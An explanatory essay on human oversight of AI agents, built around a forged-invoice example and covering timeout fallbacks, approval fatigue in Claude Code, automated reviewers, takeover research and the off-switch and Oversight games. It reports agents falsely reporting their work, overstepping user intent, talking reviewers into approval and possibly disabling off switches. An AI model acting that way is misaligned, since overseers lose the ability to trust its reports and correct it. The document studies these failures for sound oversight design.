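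HEM's general list doesn't include refusing the action and letting the agent continue with other work. Sill's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a commercial product that checks agents' transactions, describes this fallback. Sill holds the order while it waits for a reviewer, and charges nothing if the reviewer rejects it or time runs out. It labels the record "escalated_rejected" in both cases, so a company would want another field showing whether anyone had reviewed the order. Sato adds refusal in version 05 for one situation. If an action needs a person's consent to the use of their data and that person doesn't reply, the runtime must deny the action.

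Waiting too long for a human decision can sometimes break the law. If an agent finds evidence of money laundering, for example, the company may have a legal deadline for reporting it. HEM's runtime counts down to that deadline. If nobody has decided in time, it escalates the case outside the company when the rule for that type of report requires it.

### Should silence ever count as approval?

HEM limits automatic approval. The runtime must check the policy first, and suspends the work if the policy forbids the action. It must reject any configuration that allows automatic approval for actions the company has labelled high-value, and log a warning if a configuration allows it for anything else. Automatic approval is also unavailable when a policy required a human in the first place, so it couldn't release the $48,000 under the invoice agent's main trigger. Sato advises against it altogether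 for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

Even with these limits, the draft doesn't rule out automatic approval when an agent has declared that it needs a human. The policy check gives little protection in that case, because the policy may have permitted the action all along. If nobody answered, the agent would go ahead with something it had doubts about. The only use the draft names for automatic approval is with thresholds that notify people without blocking the agent, where there is nothing to approve because the agent never stopped.

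That can still be reasonable when mistakes are cheap and easy to correct. Say the agent is unsure which department should pay the $90 stationery bill. If there is a 10 per cent chance of charging the wrong one, and correcting it takes $5 of somebody's time, going ahead costs 50 cents on average, which is less than it would cost to chase a manager for an answer.

By contrast, if paying the invoice late costs the company $480, paying without an answer is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is below 1 per cent. The fraud rate among the company's past invoices might be that low, but the rate may be higher among requests that go unanswered, because a forger can send an invoice when nobody is likely to answer, such as the evening before a public holiday.

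An overseer's silence is also weak evidence of what they think. When HEM's runtime can't confirm that a message arrived, it starts the timer from the delivery attempt, so time may run out without the manager ever seeing the request. Sato treats a failure to reply as implicitly delegating the decision to the fallback, and advises companies to list only people who have agreed to respond promptly. This is good advice, but people who have agreed may still be unable to reply, for example because they are ill.

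### How long a wait can last

HEM gives each person on the list a time limit of at least 60 seconds. Each person may defer once, for no longer than their original limit. If three people have ten minutes each and all defer for the maximum, the wait is

3 × (10 + 10) = 60 minutes.

The runtime also has up to 30 seconds to notify each new person after the previous one runs out of time. With two such notices, the total is 61 minutes, or 31 minutes if nobody replies. A second trigger can lengthen the wait if the company allows it. Both figures cover only the time until the final fallback, and if that fallback is suspension, the work can remain frozen indefinitely.

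HEM counts time limits in seconds, but the invoice agent's rule gives the manager four working hours. With a four-hour limit, a request sent at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon would expire at 8:30 that evening and pass to the finance director, who has probably gone home too. The company's own software would have to adjust the limit for evenings and weekends.

Version 05 can end a wait early. If an overseer shows no activity for five minutes (the default), the runtime sends a reminder. It may send three, and after the third goes unanswered it must treat her time as expired, even if some remains. If the reminders come five minutes apart, the manager's four hours could shrink to about 20 minutes. She might spend those 20 minutes on the phone to the supplier, which is what the handoff was for. To preserve the four hours, the company would have to space the reminders at least 60 minutes apart.

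The same version stops people from approving anything for 30 minutes by default if their recent approvals suggest fatigue. Someone with a ten-minute limit could lose their whole turn, so Sato requires a second person on the list.

Late answers also need a rule. In version 07 of Sato's draft, the runtime rejects and logs any decision on a request that is no longer pending. If the manager replies while the finance director is considering the case, her answer still seems to count, because the request is pending again and she is on the list. If she replies on Monday, after the list has run out and the runtime has suspended the payment, the draft is unclear about whether her answer counts. Suspended work stays pending, but an exhausted list is also treated as a separate, final state in which decisions are invalid. A company should decide in advance how to handle this case, preferably by letting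 the manager reopen the request.

### Planning who decides, and for how long

A fixed time limit followed by a fixed fallback can go badly wrong, as a group of researchers found when they used one for their own meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California that gave each member of a research group a software assistant named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk, and it reached people through their workstations, mobile phones and Palm handheld computers.

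The agent Friday at first learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself.

This helped, but the system still made mistakes once it was running around the clock. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a timeout forced it to choose. Another timeout led Tambe's assistant to volunteer him for a presentation he didn't want to give. His assistant also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. One Friday agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule that didn't account for the other attendees.

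The timeout failures all happened because Friday made the decision itself after five minutes without an answer, even though it had asked because it wasn't good enough at making that decision.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handoff with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that specifies who decides and for how long. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide". A sequence can also include an action that gains time, written D, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. HDA means asking the human, gaining time if no answer comes, and letting the agent decide if there is still no answer.

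To compare strategies, they calculate what each is worth on average. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> the expected value of a decision by the human and by the agent, and *W*(*t*) the cost of having waited until *t*. Asking the human until time *T* and then letting the agent decide is worth

∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) · [*Q*<sub>H</sub>(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + P(no answer by *T*) · [*Q*<sub>A</sub>(*T*) − *W*(*T*)].

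The first part covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers the rest. Acting to gain time has its own drawback but slows the growth of *W*.

For the invoice, with invented figures, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of fraud, so paying without an answer loses $960 on average. The manager answers within four hours 80 per cent of the time and always decides correctly. If the agent pays whenever she doesn't answer, the average loss is 0.2 × $960 = $192. Now suppose that the agent can instead arrange a two-day extension with the supplier for $100, and that somebody answers within those two days 95 per cent of the time. The average loss falls to 0.2 × ($100 + 0.05 × $960), or about $30. Buying time would be worthwhile at any price up to $912. (The agent should request the extension through the supplier's verified contact details, not by replying to the suspicious email.)

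Planning the whole sequence also deals with the 50 postponements, because the agent can take into account that one long delay would bother people less than many short ones. In experiments, agents made more decisions alone when the penalty for delaying was very low or very high than when it was moderate. A company therefore can't assume that reducing the penalty will always lead to more human decisions.

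The new method ran for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. Scerri and colleagues describe these decisions as consistently sensible, which is encouraging, but the evidence is not independent because the system served their own research group. Users also asked for more control, and the researchers added fixed constraints that could forbid or require an action.

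In these terms, HEM's list of names is a strategy that tries several humans in turn and usually doesn't end with the agent. Automatic approval adds the agent's choice as the last step, which is how the research meeting came to be cancelled. HEM has no step for asking the people affected for more time. A deferral gives the overseer longer to think, but nobody tells the waiting supplier why there is a delay.

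### What cars do when the driver doesn't respond

Carmakers face a harder problem, because a car on a motorway can't stay still while it waits for an answer. UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane while the driver does something else. The original 2020 version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

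When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, a warning that must intensify within four seconds. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving itself. If the driver hasn't taken over, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started, though it may begin immediately after a severe failure. In the basic manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

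If the system knows in advance that it can't continue, for example because the motorway is about to end, it must ask early enough to stop before that point without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 to stop at that rate of braking, so the system has to ask at least 520 metres ahead. Likewise, an agent working with a budget or on a migration should ask while it can still reach a safe waiting state without an answer.

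The comparison is imperfect. The car's system monitors whether the driver is in the seat, belted and able to respond, whereas the invoice agent's runtime usually can't tell whether the manager is reading the request or asleep. Ten seconds may be enough for some drivers to regain control, but it is too short to phone a supplier.

A car also has roughly the same last resort everywhere, which is to stop. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but usually better than driving on with nobody in control. Software agents have no single fallback like this. Stopping is right for the payment but wrong for a migration that has just blocked edits, so somebody has to define and test a fallback for each task. A stopped car also has its hazard lights on, whereas a colleague who opens a half-copied supplier database will see nothing wrong unless the runtime has marked it as unfinished.

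## How well do people review requests and take over?

A reviewer can answer in time and still be wrong. Most of the earlier calculations for the $48,000 invoice assumed that the accounts manager spots every forgery she sees, but whether she does depends partly on what the agent asks her to do.

To answer an approval request, the overseer has to judge one proposed action. She has to notice that the account numbers differ and find out why, but she can ignore the rest of the agent's work. In a takeover, she also has to work out what the agent has done, what it has left half finished and what has changed since, and then do the remaining work herself. If the supplier migration stops after 6,000 records, for example, she has to know which database the payment software is using before she can safely correct anything.

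Someone can be good at taking over from an agent but bad at reviewing its requests, or the reverse. An engineer who could easily finish a migration the agent started might still approve a forged invoice because it is the fortieth request they have reviewed that day.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The difficulty of taking over from a machine was a concern long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at industrial plants run by computers, where a human operator stepped in when something went wrong. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest cases. The computer also does the ordinary work that used to keep the operator in practice.

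An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the expert may control the plant like a beginner, just when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual skill to control. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through manual work, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

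Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. In manually run plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has only minimal information to act on. Operators can't watch all day either, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

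Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the most spending on human training. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. An accounts manager could process a random batch of invoices herself every week. This would also provide the sample of routine cases that learning to defer requires. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge wanted training to cover general strategies. For invoices, one such strategy is to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

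Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and parts of it apply poorly to office work. Approving a payment requires no physical skill, and the manager has hours to decide, whereas a plant operator may have minutes. The points about knowledge and attention apply better. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, so an agent that rarely asks leaves its overseer out of practice. Constant requests, however, may wear out the overseer's attention.

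### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested drivers in non-critical conditions, with and without a second task. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph, and the car prompted them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

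In a study described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control of the car. Drivers with a second task responded more slowly and varied more. The slowest response took more than twice the ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows before the car begins to stop. That driver might have responded faster if the situation had been urgent. But these drivers knew another request would come within a minute, and someone who hadn't touched the wheel for an hour might do worse. The researchers recommend designing for the range of times instead of only the average.

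Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the mean takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Age had no consistent effect. Takeover times varied more when the mean was longer. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) cites an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds from earlier research.

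Designing around an average like that can be dangerous. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in their slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers could have been much slower than the means, and that the drivers who crash are the outliers. The same applies to the time limit on an approval request. If the manager replies after 40 minutes on average, a 40-minute limit could cut off a large share of her answers.

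The warning also has to come early enough for a person to act on it. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports tests of two real cars at the limits of what their systems could handle. The warning came only about half a second before the cars drifted out of their lane, so even a driver with an average reaction time would have been too late.

Takeover time usually ends when manual driving starts, so a driver with an excellent takeover time might still fail to deal with whatever caused the request. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

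With more time, people may even respond more slowly but better. Liang et al. (2025) attribute this finding to the meta-analysis in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, but Martens and Zhang say the meta-analysis examined only time, not quality. A manager who approves the invoice payment eight seconds after the request arrives hasn't phoned the supplier, so a company that judges its overseers by how quickly they respond rewards them for skipping that check. For takeovers, the company could instead measure how long it takes to get the work running safely again and how many errors the overseer makes in the first hour.

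### How often users approve

Much of the evidence on approval requests comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. It takes the high acceptance rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

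The approval rate alone doesn't show how well people review requests. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97 per cent, but the careless reviewer stops only about one dangerous request on average. If only five requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent, and a rate of 97 per cent would be a sign of too many refusals.

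Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

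Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

The human testers added very little to the automated review. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. Using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

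The 13.6 per cent figure may not hold in other workplaces, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some may also have reasoned that no command could do harm in a test environment. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Anthropic doesn't report whether it ruled this out. It also published the results to justify having the automated reviewer replace most approval requests by default in its own product.

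Still, the testers missed commands that were meant to be obvious, and a forged invoice is harder to spot. If the accounts manager caught only 13.6 per cent of forgeries, asking her about the $48,000 would be worthwhile only when the chance of fraud exceeded about one in 326, compared with one in 2,400 if she caught them all. She would probably do better than the testers, because it is her company's money and she gets fewer requests.

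Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

In an earlier test, the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

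People seem more willing to object to a whole plan than to a single command. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more preferences about them. Either way, a company could have the agent ask for approval of a plan and then only of departures from it. This alone wouldn't catch the forged invoice, because the plan "pay all matched invoices" looks fine until the changed account turns up.

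People also find ways to avoid requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. For example, a rule that allows any Python program to run also allows programs that delete files.

Experienced users are more likely than new users to let an agent act without approving each action, but they still supervise it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The paper interprets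 this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That could be a sensible use of attention, but it relies on the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly. The figures also don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

### What the overseer needs to see

Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how much better the testers would have done with a clearer request. A good handoff record can't make anyone read it, but it can make the important difference hard to miss. For the invoice, with invented details, it might look like this:

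```
REQUEST 2217, VERSION 1             Sent 11:10, answer by 15:10

DECISION      Pay $48,000 to an account nobody has verified?
SUPPLIER      212, Harlow Castings, 31 payments since 2019
PROPOSED      Account ending 7719, from invoice HC-0931
VERIFIED      Account ending 3048, checked by phone in March 2024
STOPPED BY    Trigger 1: changed account, amount over $5,000

DONE SO FAR   Matched the invoice to purchase order 5540
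              No money sent, no change to the vendor file
NOT CHECKED   Whether the supplier has changed banks
              Whether the email really came from the supplier
NEXT STEP     Phone the supplier on the number from March 2024,
              not the number on the invoice

SOURCES       Invoice | Email and sender details | Purchase order
              Vendor file and its history | Past payments
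OPTIONS       Pay 7719 | Pay 3048 | Reject | Hold for phone check
              Take over | Decline to decide
NO ANSWER     Goes to the finance director; no money moves
VALID WHILE   The invoice is unpaid and unaltered, and nobody has
              reported the account as fraudulent

AGENT'S NOTE  "Supplier appears to have changed banks. Routine."
(unverified)
```

The two account numbers appear together near the top because the decision depends on the difference between them. Without the "not checked" field, a manager might assume that the agent had already confirmed the sender. "Valid while" lists the facts that the runtime will check again before it pays.

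A takeover needs a different record. For the half-finished migration, the overseer would need to know that 6,000 of 10,000 records are in the new database, that the payment software already uses it, and how to switch back. She would also need a list of failed attempts and of steps that would do damage if repeated. An agent can easily leave out failed attempts if it eventually found a way around them. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

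Every field in the record takes time to read, so more information isn't always better. A company could test two versions of the record by mixing forged invoices into the manager's requests and comparing how many she catches with each version.

### When the agent writes the summary

In the example, the runtime fills in everything except the agent's note, mostly from the company's own systems. If the agent wrote the whole record, which would be easier and might make it more pleasant to read, the manager would be judging the agent's work by the agent's own description of it. An agent deceived by the forged email would describe the new account as a routine update. Liu and colleagues found that some agents also report falsely on what they have done.

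To reduce this risk, Anthropic gives its automated reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Otherwise, the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. The reviewer did worse on a test of overstepping when Anthropic included the explanations and the tool output. But without them, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

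The manager can't work that way, because the evidence she needs is in the documents. Attaching them would solve this. In CHAP, the protocol from Shahid and colleagues, an agent's output can cite the tool calls behind it, with fingerprints of each tool's input and output. The manager could then open the email the agent had read and confirm that nobody had altered it since.

But a fingerprint doesn't prove the email is genuine, and CHAP doesn't protect against an agent that invents a citation. The runtime should therefore fetch each document itself instead of relying on the agent's copy. It should also attach a fixed set of documents for each kind of request, because an agent that chose its own sources could leave out the one that contradicts it. The most useful evidence is whatever the forger couldn't have written, such as the account details from 2024 or the supplier's answer on the phone.

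### Recording decisions and changing shifts

CHAP also specifies what to keep after the overseer decides. If she changes the agent's output before approving it, the record contains the original, the exact changes, the result, her name and her reasons. An optional field records whether she kept the agent's decision and improved how it was expressed, or replaced it with a different decision. In one of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a junior lawyer approves a contract that limits liability to 12 months' fees. A partner recognises that the client has special terms and changes the limit to 24 months, which counts as a different decision.

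In the invoice example, a manager who corrects a typing error in the payment reference keeps the agent's decision, while one who pays the old account replaces it. If managers often replace decisions, the agent's judgement needs improving. If they mostly make small corrections, it may only need a better template. These records can miss some of the agent's errors, because managers may approve requests without reading them. Shahid and colleagues also warn that reviewers can be biased, inconsistent or rushed, so a company shouldn't automatically treat their changes as correct.

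In CHAP, a participant who abstains instead of letting the time run out can give a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on authority. The right next step depends on the reason. If the manager has a conflict of interest, the request should go to the finance director at once, before the four hours are up. If the evidence is insufficient, somebody should first find what is missing, because the finance director would probably abstain too if sent the same record.

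Overseers also have to hand work to each other when a shift ends. Shahid and colleagues describe a customer support lead who starts at 3 a.m. and spends 20 minutes piecing together the night's events from a 200-message chat and two other systems. In CHAP, the outgoing lead instead sends a proposal that lists the open tasks, with a note on them. In their example, one task is waiting for a customer, another is with the legal team, and the third has a draft reply that looks ready but quotes an outdated shipping policy. The note warns the next shift not to approve that draft.

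Once the incoming lead accepts, the software reassigns the tasks. A company would need to set a deadline for accepting, or a request could stay with someone who has gone home. The example is invented, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP still needs pilots and comparative studies.

### Structured handovers in hospitals

Hospitals have tested structured handovers on real patients. Starmer et al. (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied nine hospitals before and after they introduced a programme called I-PASS for residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The name is a reminder of what a handover should contain. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* gives the five parts, which have rough equivalents for an agent:

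| I-PASS element | Equivalent for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | How much money is at risk, and how soon |
| Patient summary | The supplier, the invoice and the changed account |
| Action list | Phone the supplier, then choose an option |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What could change, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The manager restates what she has understood |

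In a study of a hospital handoff program covering 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23 per cent (Becker's Hospital Review, *Handoff program can reduce medical errors*). Injuries due to errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, and handovers took no longer than before (Medical Xpress, 2014).

These are large improvements, but the study can't show that I-PASS caused all of them. Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* points out that the study wasn't randomised and had no control group over the same period, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. The programme also combined the five-part format with training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep people using it, so the format alone might have achieved much less.

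A later study shows that better handovers don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the programme began, eight of nine aspects of quality were still notably better than before, but outcomes such as readmissions did not differ significantly. These outcomes have many other causes, so a real benefit might have been too small to detect.

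I-PASS is indirect evidence about AI agents. Both people in a hospital handover are doctors who share much of the same training, and the one leaving knows the patient and can answer questions. An agent may have misunderstood the case from the start, and a standard format would then only present the misunderstanding more clearly.

Getting people to use the format is I-PASS's most obvious difficulty, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, and software has an advantage here. The paper cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73 to 96 per cent and halved communication errors. A runtime could go further and block any record with an empty field, although it couldn't check whether the contents were useful.

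I-PASS ends with the receiver restating the case, which an ordinary approve button doesn't require. Before accepting an approval, the invoice software could require the manager to state how she verified the account. It could ask who she spoke to at the supplier and on what number, which would be harder to answer without making the call. Asking her to type the account number would achieve little, since she could copy it from the screen.

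## How much human oversight is worth its cost?

If the accounts manager has to state who she spoke to at the supplier, she will probably catch more forgeries. She will also spend longer on each request, and genuine suppliers will wait longer for their money. Horvitz's calculation represented the burden of asking a question as a single number and assumed the answer would be correct. A company deciding which actions need approval also has to allow for delays, errors the manager misses and legitimate payments she rejects.

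### When a request pays for itself

For a proposed action, let

- *p* be the chance that the action is wrong
- *d* be the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- *L* be the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- *c* be the cost of the reviewer's time
- *w* be the cost of the delay
- *f* be the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action
- *B* be the value of a good action.

If the agent acts without asking, the action is worth (1 − *p*) · *B* − *p* · *L* on average. If it asks, the action is worth

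(1 − *p*) · (1 − *f*) · *B* − *p* · (1 − *d*) · *L* − *c* − *w*.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the agent should ask when

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*.

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes, including the loss from stopping good actions.

For the $48,000 invoice, suppose *p* is 0.02, *d* is 0.7, *c* is $10, *w* is $20, *f* is 0.05 and *B* is $200 (all invented). *B* is small because the company owes the money regardless of when it pays, and paying on time only avoids a late fee and an annoyed supplier. A review then prevents an average loss of $672 and costs $39.80. The review would still be worthwhile if the manager caught only 5 per cent of forgeries, or if the chance of fraud were one in 800.

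The calculation also shows why a fixed money limit is a poor trigger by itself. A request is worthwhile for payments above about $2,800 when the chance of error is 2 per cent, but only for those above about $114,000 when a person has verified the account and the chance of error is one in 2,000.

Estimating the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. Anthropic gives one indication of how much waiting for approval slows work. Among its business customers, people who let an automated reviewer replace most approval requests in Claude Code submit about 25 per cent more sets of code changes. But these people may have been more productive already, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

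For some systems, the delay alone rules out human review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that having a human in the loop is often impractical because decisions happen too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. The report also describes sandboxing, which limits what an agent can affect and so lowers *L* in the formula. For example, a company could keep only enough money for this week's supplier payments in the account the agent uses, which would cap the loss regardless of how well anyone reviews requests.

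### When more requests mean less protection

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but a reviewer who gets more requests may catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong and would lose $1,000 each. A review costs $1. These figures are also invented:

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the riskiest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments among those reviewed | 10 | 8 |
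| Share of them caught | 20% | 80% |
| Losses prevented | $2,000 | $6,400 |
| Cost of reviews | $1,000 | $50 |
| Net benefit | $1,000 | $6,350 |

Even if reviews were free, the company would lose less money by reviewing 50 payments than by reviewing all of them.

Judging each request separately ignores how it reduces the reviewer's attention to the others. The other 950 payments include two wrong ones. If the reviewer still catches 80 per cent of errors, checking one more payment costs $1 and prevents an average loss of $1.68, so it looks worthwhile. But if the catch rate falls evenly from 80 to 20 per cent over those 950 requests, each extra request lowers it by about 0.06 percentage points, which lets through about $5 in additional losses among the riskiest 50.

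How far this applies depends on how steeply the reviewer's attention falls as the workload grows. If the reviewer caught 80 per cent of errors whatever the workload, checking everything would be the better policy, with a net benefit of $7,000. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but fatigue may not have been the only reason.

The company also needs some way to rank payments by risk. Fifty payments picked at random would include only half a wrong payment on average, for a net benefit of $350. But the ranking doesn't have to be very good. If the top 50 included just two of the ten wrong payments, reviewing them would beat reviewing everything. A forger who learned how the ranking worked could keep their payments out of the top 50, so the company should also review some low-risk payments at random.

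### The off-switch game

A company can write triggers for the situations it foresees, but in other situations the agent has to decide for itself whether to involve a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to examine when a machine built to serve someone has an incentive to let that person switch it off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Acting at once bypasses the human, much like disabling the off switch. The robot's goal is the best outcome for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be for her.

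Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

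This is at least 2 when *e* is at most 0.4. If the robot were instead 95 per cent sure that the action was good, the limit would be 0.05. With these equal stakes, deferring is better whenever the human is wrong less often than the robot's best guess.

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a human, and has something to lose if the human might be wrong. Not deferring can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is certain but mistaken is dangerous, and the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were much too sure of their own success.

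More generally, let *U* be the action's value to the human and π(*U*) the probability that she allows an action of that value. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over what the robot believes about *U*. If the human is always right, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot free information about the action. If the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

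Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's willingness to approve an action rises with its value, and a correction means she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows when the robot is less certain and when her approvals follow the action's real value more closely.

If the overseer approves everything, both terms are zero and the robot has no reason to ask. If asking had even a small drawback, a robot that served her well would stop asking. So a manager who clicks "approve" by reflex might do more harm than just letting one forgery through. If developers train the agent on her decisions, it could learn that asking her is pointless.

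Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty to make it defer to humans makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game, in which the robot learns the human's preferences from signals she sends. If she is fallible, the robot still has to be uncertain to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough.

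The original game has only one decision, asking carries no penalty, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, gather information and decide for itself. Today's agents also don't generally choose actions by calculating a person's utility. The game is therefore better as a guide to designing agents than as a prediction of what the invoice agent will do. A runtime that holds the payment doesn't depend on the agent's incentives.

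### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extended the idea to a series of decisions in which oversight has a cost. They leave a trained agent as it is and add a control layer around it. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer chooses whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee":

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
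|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The human can keep or replace the action, or shut the agent down |

The human can't intervene when the agent acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing a stop would be impossible or too expensive, so safety depends on the agent asking. If the agent asks and the human trusts it, the action still goes ahead unexamined, as it does when someone approves a request by reflex.

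Their main theorem is about a single change of behaviour. If the agent would do better by playing instead of asking in some situation, the change can't make the human worse off. The proof needs two assumptions. The game has to be a "Markov potential game", in which each side's expected total reward splits into a shared part Φ and a separate part that its own behaviour can't affect:

*V*(agent) = Φ + a term that depends only on how the human behaves

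*V*(human) = Φ + a term that depends only on how the agent behaves.

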